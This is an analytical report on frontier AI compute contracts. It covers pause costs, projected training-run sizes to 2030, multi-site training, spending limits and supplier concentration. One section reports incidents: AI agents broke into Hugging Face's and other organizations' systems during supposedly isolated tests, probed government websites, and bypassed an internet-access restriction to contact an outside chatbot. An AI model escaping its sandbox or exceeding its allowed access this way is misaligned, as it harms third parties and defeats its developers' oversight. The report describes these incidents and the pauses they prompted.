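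GPT-5 illustrates the risk of predicting training runs from compute deals. A contract gives the developer capacity, but the size of the final run also depends on methods, data and deadlines. A new method can make experiments a better use of the chips than a larger final run for a year or more.

### What a two-week pause costs

Fixed payments seem to make pausing expensive, since the developer has to pay for chips it isn't using. At the rates of the first half of 2026, two weeks of all the compute that Anthropic used for training, research and internal work cost:

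$5.93 billion ÷ 26 weeks × 2 weeks = $0.46 billion

If the division by use was the same in the third quarter, the figure rose to about $1 billion. Both figures assume that everything except serving users stops. A pause covering only final training runs would affect much less of the capacity. If those runs used 10 to 20 percent of it, their share cost about $50 million to $90 million for two weeks in the first half of the year.

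Anthropic owes most of the $0.46 billion whether or not it pauses, so the figure is also not really the cost of the pause. Anthropic loses the research it would have done during the pause, but it frees up two weeks of capacity, which it can use to serve some of the customers it has been turning away.

Anthropic spent about $0.18 billion serving paying customers in an average two-week period. The table shows what it could earn if the extra capacity brought in the same $6.84 of revenue per dollar as the existing capacity.

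| Share of the paused capacity moved to customers | Increase in capacity for customers | Extra revenue | Extra revenue minus the $0.46 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | −$0.46 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $0.31 billion | −$0.14 billion |
| 25% | 62% | $0.78 billion | +$0.32 billion |
| 50% | 125% | $1.56 billion | +$1.10 billion |

Anthropic would cover the whole bill by moving about 15 percent of the paused capacity to customers, or about 18 percent after paying its sales partners and marketing costs. The lower rows are less realistic because customers would have to more than double their use within days to fill half of the paused capacity, and many would need a lower price to do so. If the extra capacity earned only half as much per dollar, Anthropic would have to move about 30 percent of it.

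During a pause, Anthropic could also use its own research chips for work that it would otherwise run on expensive short-term rentals. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, or about $0.77 billion every two weeks. It would save money only if it could let some rentals lapse, which is unlikely in two weeks but more likely in two months. Anthropic expected to use more short-term compute in the near term (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026), so it probably still had rentals to replace at the end of 2026.

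The larger cost of a pause is delayed revenue growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If a two-week pause delayed all of that growth by two weeks and the company never caught up, its annualized revenue would be almost $5 billion lower than otherwise, and it would lose almost that much over a year. That loss is about five times the third-quarter cost of the paused capacity. This is close to a worst case, because some of the growth comes from customers adopting existing models, but it suggests that a developer worried about the cost of pausing should worry more about its competitors than about its cloud contracts.

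### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, even though its compute contracts were very large compared with its revenue. The first pause came after a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test in July. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

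In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

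At $50 billion a year, two weeks of all OpenAI's compute cost about $1.9 billion. If about three quarters still went to research and development, as in 2024, that share cost $1.4 billion. The August pause covered only some RL training, so it must have affected much less. OpenAI hasn't published what it did with the chips. In August it could have used them to serve customers or run other experiments. It had fewer alternatives in September, because that pause also covered some uses of finished models.

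Anthropic also paused some work after Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during tests that were meant to be isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier RL tasks for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that large compute commitments don't prevent a developer from stopping some training for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about longer pauses, because each followed a specific failure that the company could try to fix, and OpenAI would have faced heavy criticism if it had carried on as before.

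### Whether the commitments keep developers racing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a much longer delay. In a September 12 essay, he argued that slowing down for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he promised not to bend to business or political pressure, saying "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

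Anthropic is more cautious in the filing. According to thezvi, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down further unless the rest of the industry does. Its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the amended version, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic was considering requiring people to review some research decisions (The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*). This could slow research without leaving any chips idle.

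David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The contracts give developers several reasons to keep developing more capable models quickly. Anthropic's payments rise steeply from late 2027, so it needs more revenue, and better models are the most obvious way to get it. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, Google can hold back money and Broadcom can charge more interest. Because Anthropic has already committed to pay for the chips, an additional experiment costs it very little.

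Anthropic could afford a long pause if its customers stayed. If revenue held at $81 billion a year and its other costs didn't rise, its roughly $237 billion in funds would last until about the end of 2030. A two-year pause from October 2026 would use only about $88 billion of that.

Unmet demand would help less in a long pause than in a short one. Serving $81 billion of revenue takes about $12 billion of compute a year at the ratio of compute to revenue in the first half of 2026, which would leave about $59 billion of the $70.7 billion of compute due in the year to September 2027 for other uses. For customers to use all $70.7 billion, use of Claude would have to rise to about six times its October level without Anthropic releasing a better model. Anthropic could rent out some of the capacity if its contracts allowed, but the price would fall if several developers did this at once.

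Customers might also leave if OpenAI and Google kept improving their models, so revenue probably wouldn't stay at $81 billion. That risk would be much smaller if the whole industry paused, but developers would still have to pay for new capacity that arrived during the pause. A developer with less cash than Anthropic, or larger bills relative to its revenue, might not be able to wait two years.

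## How much larger the contracts let training runs become

A developer that isn't pausing can use its new capacity to train a larger model. The size of the run depends on how much of the capacity it gets and for how long:

C = s × R × T

C is the run's total FLOP, and T is its length in seconds. R is the number of operations per second that all the developer's chips deliver in practice, and s is the share of those chips that works on the run.

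The formula works well for a run that outsiders know something about. xAI trained Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, on at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, perhaps for about 120 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If xAI used the whole cluster at 40 percent utilisation, the run came to:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 120 days × 86,400 seconds = 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

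EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, gives roughly 4 × 10²⁶.

### Runs on 1, 5 and 10 gigawatts

At 40 percent utilisation, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems delivers about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

A developer is unlikely to give all its chips to one run. In 2024, final training runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. A single 100-day run that uses 7 percent of a year's compute occupies about a quarter of the chips while it lasts, so the table shows a run on a quarter of the chips as well as a run on all of them.

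| Developer's capacity | Run on a quarter of the chips | Run on all the chips | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 to 28 |
| 5 gigawatts | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 35 to 140 |
| 10 gigawatts | 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 70 to 280 |

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The leading closed models of 2026 don't seem to have public estimates, and some of those runs were probably larger. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. In 100 days, that site could have completed a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4.

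The figures in the table depend on which chips the developer uses and how efficiently it uses them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates only 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 100 days on 10 gigawatts, because it assumes older GB200 systems and 30 percent utilisation. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would cut the Vera Rubin figures by more than three quarters. A run made up mostly of RL would also be smaller, since RL uses chips less efficiently.

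OpenAI's data centers had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, apparently at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Their peak was about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The 13 to 19 gigawatts that OpenAI appears to have signed for would reach 53 to 78 × 10²¹ if Vera Rubin systems filled all of it. If OpenAI's largest training run used the same share of its compute for the same length of time, it could therefore be about 16 to 23 times as large as at the end of 2025.

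If all that capacity takes until mid-2030 to open, OpenAI's compute would only about double each year. Training runs have been growing roughly twice as fast, so OpenAI would need to sign more contracts or use its capacity differently to keep up.

### What has made training runs grow

EPRI estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90 percent confidence range of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch often rounds this to 4 to 5. The growth comes from three factors that multiply together:

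growth in training compute = growth in the run's power × growth in computation per watt × growth in run length

| Yearly growth | Historical | EPRI's assumption to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Computation per watt | 1.26 to 1.4 times | 1.33 to 1.52 times |
| Run length | 1.26 to 1.5 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

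The last row of assumptions follows from the other three. If training runs lengthen more slowly than before and total compute stays on trend, power has to grow faster. The higher efficiency assumption includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which leading developers seem to have mostly made already.

A developer can increase the power for a training run by obtaining more power overall or by giving the run a larger share of what it has. Grok 3's cluster, Colossus, could draw about 150 megawatts, around seven times as much as the one used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. xAI built Colossus largely to train its own models, but a developer with many customers may find it harder to give one run a larger share of its power.

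If a developer doubles its power in a year, as Anthropic plans to do in 2027, and computation per watt improves by a factor of 1.25, its total compute grows by a factor of 2.5. To make its largest training run five times as large, it would need another factor of two from something other than power and efficiency.

The gap may be a little smaller in practice. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so computation per watt at the largest sites is improving by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A developer that doubled its power would then get 2.9 times the compute and still need another factor of about 1.75.

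### How long a developer can close the gap

A developer can close the gap by giving the run a larger share of its chips, but only for a limited time. If the run starts with a quarter of the developer's chips and its share doubles each year, it uses half after one year and all after two. Long before that, the developer would have too little compute left for customers, experiments and generating data. Half is probably close to the practical limit for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

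It can also train for longer. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train. Falcon-180B, an Emirati model, took 180 days, the longest disclosed run among recent large models. EPRI calculates that runs would last about 200 days by 2030 if their length grew 15 percent a year. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 days would close the gap for one more year.

Very long runs eventually defeat their purpose, because a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and finish on the same day with a better model. If a run can't change its chips or methods midway, its useful output is proportional to:

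L × e^(−gL)

A run's output is highest when L = 1/g, where L is its length in years and g is the continuous rate at which chips and methods improve. EPRI cites an earlier study that put the limit on run length at 14 to 15 months, which corresponds to chips and methods together improving about 2.3 times a year. EPRI also cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Combined with chips that improve 1.33 times a year, that would lower the limit to about nine months. The limit isn't strict, because developers can add some new methods during a run, but competition gives them a reason to stop earlier.

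Doubling both the share and the length would therefore keep a run growing fivefold for about two years. Considering only the share, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly estimates one to two years. It uses spending figures up to mid-2025, so the extra time it estimates would run out around 2026 or 2027. Developers that haven't yet raised the share would have more time.

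The industry's total computing capacity also limits how fast training runs can grow. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data on chip sales. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that capacity rises by about half each year. This can continue for several years because frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, but they would have to outbid other users for a growing share of the chips.

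### Projections for 2030

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report projects that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if current trends continue. Existing growth rates imply a model trained with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by then, though 100,000 times is possible, according to the report.

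EPRI's white paper based the power projection on about 100 megawatts for the largest run in early 2025 and growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* cautions that the researchers didn't model the limits on power supply in detail, and that growth at the upper end of the range may not be feasible.

The multiples of GPT-4's compute come from an older study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. They are hard to reconcile with the growth of five times a year that Bengio and colleagues also give. Over the seven years from 2023, growing five times a year would multiply GPT-4's compute by about 78,000, and growing four times a year would multiply it by about 16,000. Reaching a multiple of 10,000 requires growth of only 3.7 times a year. The 100,000 figure is a limit set by chip production, so it doesn't show that a developer could also get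 the power and money.

Converting the projections into FLOP makes them comparable. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table assumes that chips in 2030 will do 2.35 times as much computation per watt as Vera Rubin, which is three years of improvement at EPRI's lower rate.

| Target for 2030 | Size of run | Power for 200 days | Power for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
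| Grok 3 plus five years at 4.2 times a year | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 8 gigawatts | 16 gigawatts |
| 100,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 30 gigawatts | 61 gigawatts |

OpenAI could reach the first target with contracts it has already signed. A run of 3 to 6 gigawatts would take between 16 and 46 percent of its 13 to 19 gigawatts, if all of that capacity were running by 2030. Anthropic's larger deals total up to about 9 gigawatts, so the run would take a third of that for 200 days or two thirds for 100 days.

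The second target is much harder. OpenAI would need 8 gigawatts, about half its contracted capacity, for 200 days, or 16 gigawatts, most or all of that capacity, for 100 days. No developer's contracts come close to the third target. EPRI thinks the world could have more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, and a run of that size would take 30 to 60 percent of it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data center AI chips, so only a company at the top of that range could attempt the third target, and only with a very long run.

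EPRI's forecast, which will soon be easier to test, implies that the largest training run should draw roughly 450 to 750 megawatts by the end of 2026. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each have enough power for a run that size, but no developer appears to have said how much power its largest run of 2026 used.

The contracts signed so far therefore support only the lower half of the 4 to 16 gigawatt range. Developers still have time to sign more for 2030, since a data center usually takes one to four years to build. They would have to sign them by about 2028, or sooner where the grid connection is slow.

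### Training one model at many sites

The power estimates treat a developer's capacity as if it were all in one place. The largest planned sites outside Ohio will each supply about 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts to computers by 2028, so a 6-gigawatt run would probably need several of them working together as one machine.

In pre-training, a model processes its data in batches. After each batch, the chips calculate a small correction to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Several sites can split each batch among them, a method called data parallelism, but they have to combine their corrections before any of them can start the next batch.

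Epoch AI worked through an example with 10 gigawatts divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. A fibre network 4,800 kilometers long connects them. The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them at a time, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Batches of more than about 1.1 billion tokens would add little, so the developer can't avoid frequent updates by making the batches enormous:

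2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch allows about a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that communication adds at most five days to the run.

- **Delay:** A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fibre, so it needs 24 milliseconds to cover the network, however little data it carries.
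- **Bandwidth:** At 16 bits each, 72 trillion corrections come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link that carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second needs 0.19 seconds to send them.

The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit. A 10-gigabit business internet connection would take 32 hours to send the same corrections once. The necessary links would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The racks alone would cost more than $150 billion, while Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million.

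Synchronization may be a bigger problem than the cost of the fibre. All the sites have to wait for the slowest, so Epoch sizes each site's share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity. A failed link or a power cut at one site can hold up the other 22. Mixing chips would make synchronization harder. Anthropic can use Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs for different jobs, but it would probably prefer a single type for a synchronized pre-training run, which would reduce the share of its capacity available for that run.

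Very small sites are also a poor fit. The smallest site in Epoch's example has 300 megawatts and enough network ports for about 44 petabits per second. A 50-megawatt site like those Anthropic has considered would have about 7 petabits per second, but the design needs 12 just to connect a site with two neighbors. Such a site could help train a smaller model or use racks with faster connections.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

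RL tolerates distance much better. Most of the chips generate attempts at tasks, and each group can run its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A site sends back its attempts and their scores, which are tiny compared with a full set of corrections, and occasionally needs an updated copy of the model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 16 trillion bits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can deliver in under three minutes.

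Only the chips that update the model have to be closely linked. The other sites can lag somewhat, though attempts from an outdated copy become less useful as the model changes. Generating synthetic training data is even easier to spread out, because the model writing the data can stay the same. Epoch AI expects these two uses to take much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt run. It chose pure pre-training for its example because that is the hardest to spread out.

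The growth of RL therefore makes scattered capacity more valuable to developers. It also makes the largest runs harder for governments to track, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out.

Google has publicly gone furthest in training models across multiple sites. According to EPRI, it trained its Gemini 1.5 models at data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and it has reportedly built training clusters with sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Nvidia tested a similar method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The test is strong evidence that distance alone doesn't prevent joint training, but two sites are much easier to synchronize than 23. Microsoft plans to connect its Fairwater data centers for training across regions.

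Some projects go further and train models over the ordinary internet, using computers that belong to many people. The compute in these projects has grown about 20-fold a year, but they are unlikely to gather as much as a frontier developer this decade, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*

Developers still prefer single sites because they are simpler to run and can handle any future training method. Epoch expects companies to split a pre-training run across several sites only when they can't get enough power at one, which is likely to happen above 10 gigawatts. Contracts that spread capacity across sites should therefore slow the growth of RL very little and the growth of pre-training somewhat more.

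### Whether spending can keep multiplying

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that developers get steady improvements only by multiplying their compute, and that the cheap ways of doing so are running out. RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and then perhaps tenfold again. At tenfold a year, that growth could continue until early 2028. Letting models think for longer also improves results, but the developer or its customer has to pay for the extra thinking every time.

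If equal improvements need ever larger multiples of compute, spending has to multiply too, though Ord doesn't set a maximum for it in the discussion. The cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to a study that EPRI cites. xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. If the cost of a leading cluster grew from there at the same rate, it would reach about $560 billion in five years, more than three fifths of Anthropic's total commitments to 2045.

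Renting the capacity for a single run looks cheaper. At the prices in the Oracle and Nscale contracts, a 100-day run on a gigawatt would cost about $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. Bengio and colleagues give a similar range of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation of models. But at 16 gigawatts, a 100-day run would cost $58 billion to $71 billion, or at least half of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in an average year from late 2027 to 2030.

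Total spending is already growing more slowly than training compute. If Bank of America's high estimate is right, hyperscalers' capital spending will be about 1.6 times as large in 2027 as in 2026. With chips that offer 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, they could buy about 2.1 times as much computing. The size of the American economy also limits how long spending can keep multiplying. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centers and their equipment reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. If that share grew 2.4-fold a year, it would pass 19 percent by early 2029.

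*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that limits on funding will make training compute grow three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. At the slower rate, the six years of growth after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years to repeat.

Another version of the argument depends on time. Because nobody knows what the next model will earn, Epoch AI expects investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much revenue it brings, and then decide on the next one. Each step also takes longer to build:

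| A developer's compute investment | What it has to arrange | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits moves that date to about 2035.

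So far, investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI committed to about seven times as much compute spending for 2026 as it had in 2024, an increase of 2.7 times a year, and Anthropic signed most of its commitments before it was clear what the earlier ones would earn. Tranches and cancellation rights let some developers commit in steps, but the steps have been very large.

### Replies to the spending argument

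In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's record share sale three months later supports that conclusion. However, The Information's account of a discussion it hosted with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital as the main bottleneck. Both can be true, since these neoclouds have less money of their own than Amazon or Google.

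Another reply is that better models may be worth much more than they cost. One participant in Ord's discussion considered a model in which an AI that can do a task twice as long is worth twice as much. Developers would then lose out whenever doubling the task length more than doubled the cost. The participant thought this was too simple, because value could rise faster than task length. *Thoughts on Toby Ord’s AI Scaling Series* suggests one possible reason, which is that a $100,000 query might solve a research problem that no number of $100 queries could. If such thresholds are common, spending that looks wasteful on average could still be worthwhile. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 fits this reply better than OpenAI's stalled revenue does, but neither company has yet earned enough to cover its spending in the late 2020s.

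Developers could also take chips from other uses instead of waiting for the whole industry to spend more. Frontier developers have only a minority of the chips, so their own compute can grow faster than the total, but this gain also runs out. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

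The case for an eventual slowdown is strong, because the share of compute devoted to a training run, the length of the run and access to other companies' chips all have limits, and spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy. The timing is less certain. Ord's argument about weaker returns could affect decisions as early as 2027. A shortage of money would take longer to affect training runs, since developers have already contracted much of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028. If investors became cautious in 2027, they would mainly reduce the capacity that opens from 2029 onward.

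## Who controls the capacity

A developer attempting a training run that needs several gigawatts usually depends on other companies for nearly all of that capacity. Some design the chips, others manufacture them or supply the memory, and others run the data centers. A few companies dominate each of these layers, though some layers are much more concentrated than others.

### Concentration at each layer

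Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

In the table, the share for chip design comes from Epoch AI's count of chip sales. The shares for manufacturing and memory are older and come from the research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). The last row is calculated from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

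| Layer | Largest shares | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing capacity | Early 2026 | Over 3,600 |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC, about 70% of revenue | Mid-2025 | About 4,900 or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% of shipments | Mid-2025 | About 4,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% of spending | Third quarter of 2026 | About 1,300 or more |
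| Buyers of AI computing under signed contracts | OpenAI 47%, Anthropic 43% of value | November 2026 | About 4,000 |

Cloud companies are the least concentrated layer in the table, though they get most of the attention in compute deals. They still compete for chips from the same few suppliers. Anthropic's accelerators come from four companies, all of which rely on TSMC to manufacture them. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says in its prospectus that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes, though market shares in memory can change a lot within a year.

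The last row overstates how much of the world's AI computing goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire counts signed contracts at face value, including upper limits that buyers may never reach. Its total also excludes capacity that Google, Meta and SpaceX build for their own use, which doesn't need a contract of this kind.

Ownership of the chips is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 40 percent for one company's share of the world's data center AI chips, which is too wide a range to show whether a single owner dominates. Ownership shares also don't show who uses the chips. Anthropic, for example, trains on TPUs that Google owns.

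### How suppliers control access

A supplier that is short of chips has to decide who gets them. In January 2026 Microsoft said it gave capacity first to its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to its researchers, and then to Azure customers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said Azure could have grown faster with more capacity, so Microsoft was giving up cloud sales to keep these priorities.

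A developer with a contract for specific capacity should be better protected than a company that rents by the hour, because the supplier owes it that capacity. The order in which the supplier serves its customers matters more for the extra chips a developer wants when a model sells better than expected. Anthropic has to show the cloud companies its prices and commercial terms because they resell Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) notes that this knowledge could influence how they allocate compute.

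Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal over new capacity. If another company offered OpenAI a gigawatt, Microsoft could take the order by matching the offer. Such a right can discourage competitors even if its holder never uses it, because a competitor may spend months planning a site and then lose the customer. Oracle nevertheless signed its $300 billion contract with OpenAI while Microsoft still had the right.

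Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. The restructuring left Microsoft with a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, worth $135 billion, according to Parameter. The Business Times' *Microsoft’s rising spending, slight cloud beat fan AI payoff worries* explains that it also left OpenAI free to reduce its reliance on Microsoft. Within days, OpenAI announced its first large contract with Amazon.

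Chips can tie a developer to a supplier even if no contract clause does. Amazon designs Trainium for its own data centers, so a developer that writes software for Trainium must adapt it before moving it to Microsoft. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic alternatives but requires more engineering. Amazon has also tied itself to Anthropic, since it runs its Rainier campus only for Anthropic's models, according to Mint.

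Amazon can hold at most 12 percent of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99 percent, but each can waive its own cap. Amazon held about 9 percent and had notes that could convert into another 11 percent, according to Bloomberg calculations that Hindustan Times published in October 2026. If it waived its cap and converted all the notes, it would own about a fifth of the company. But Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board.

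Amazon and Google probably get more influence over Anthropic from the financing they release in stages than from their shares. Several other suppliers also own shares, and some of them compete with each other, which makes it harder for any one supplier to direct Anthropic's purchases.

SpaceXAI has more direct control, because from early 2027 it can take its capacity back on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, described Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents this capacity. If SpaceXAI wanted the chips for a larger Grok model, Anthropic could lose a supplier that accounts for about 44 percent of what it owes in the year to September 2027.

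SpaceXAI would lose about $37 billion a year in rent if it took the capacity back, so it would probably do so only if another tenant offered more or if it expected its own models to earn more from the chips. The second possibility is more worrying for Anthropic because it is most likely when computing is scarce and hard to replace.

### Dependence on cloud companies for sales

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's Claude through their customers' existing cloud accounts. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

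Reuters calculated that in 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales. Their share may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, while sales through the three clouds came to about $7.8 billion:

$2.7 billion ÷ $7.8 billion ≈ 35 cents per dollar

The cloud companies' actual share was probably lower, because Anthropic has other sales partners. But even 25 cents would be a large increase and would suggest that the cloud companies' bargaining power over sales had grown along with Anthropic's revenue.

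Anthropic wouldn't lose all 48 percent if the three companies stopped selling Claude, since customers can also buy from Anthropic directly. But many would have to approve a new supplier and move their data, and some would instead choose another model their cloud already offered.

Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20 percent of what Azure earned from OpenAI's models but now keeps all of it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. OpenAI therefore gets nothing directly when a business buys access to its models through Azure instead of from OpenAI.

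### How much the cloud companies depend on two customers

Cloud providers also depend on AI developers for future revenue. In late 2026, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a combined backlog, or revenue under contract but not yet earned, of about $2.48 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for an estimated 45 percent of it.

The companies don't regularly break down their backlog by customer, so the table compares three estimates. For the first, *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026) calculates percentages from a chart that the market commentator Oguz Erkan posted on X. The second is by the investment bank Jefferies and is reported in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*. The third divides the value of the known contracts by the backlog, using OpenAI's headline sums and Anthropic's minimums.

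| Supplier | Backlog | The two developers' share, October 2026 chart | Jefferies, end of June 2026 | Known contracts ÷ backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion | 51% (OpenAI alone) | – | 45% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 46% | 30–40% | 44% |
| Amazon | $578 billion | 46% | 45–50% | 43% |
| Google | $561 billion | 36% (Anthropic alone) | 40% | 22% |

The estimates for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are close enough to show that each depends on the two developers for roughly two fifths to half of its backlog. Google's share is less certain. The chart's 36 percent is about $200 billion, which matches an earlier press report of Anthropic's commitment to Google, but the minimum in Anthropic's filing is $121.3 billion. Google may also be counting part of Anthropic's further TPU purchase, which has no fixed price. If it isn't, its share could be closer to 22 percent.

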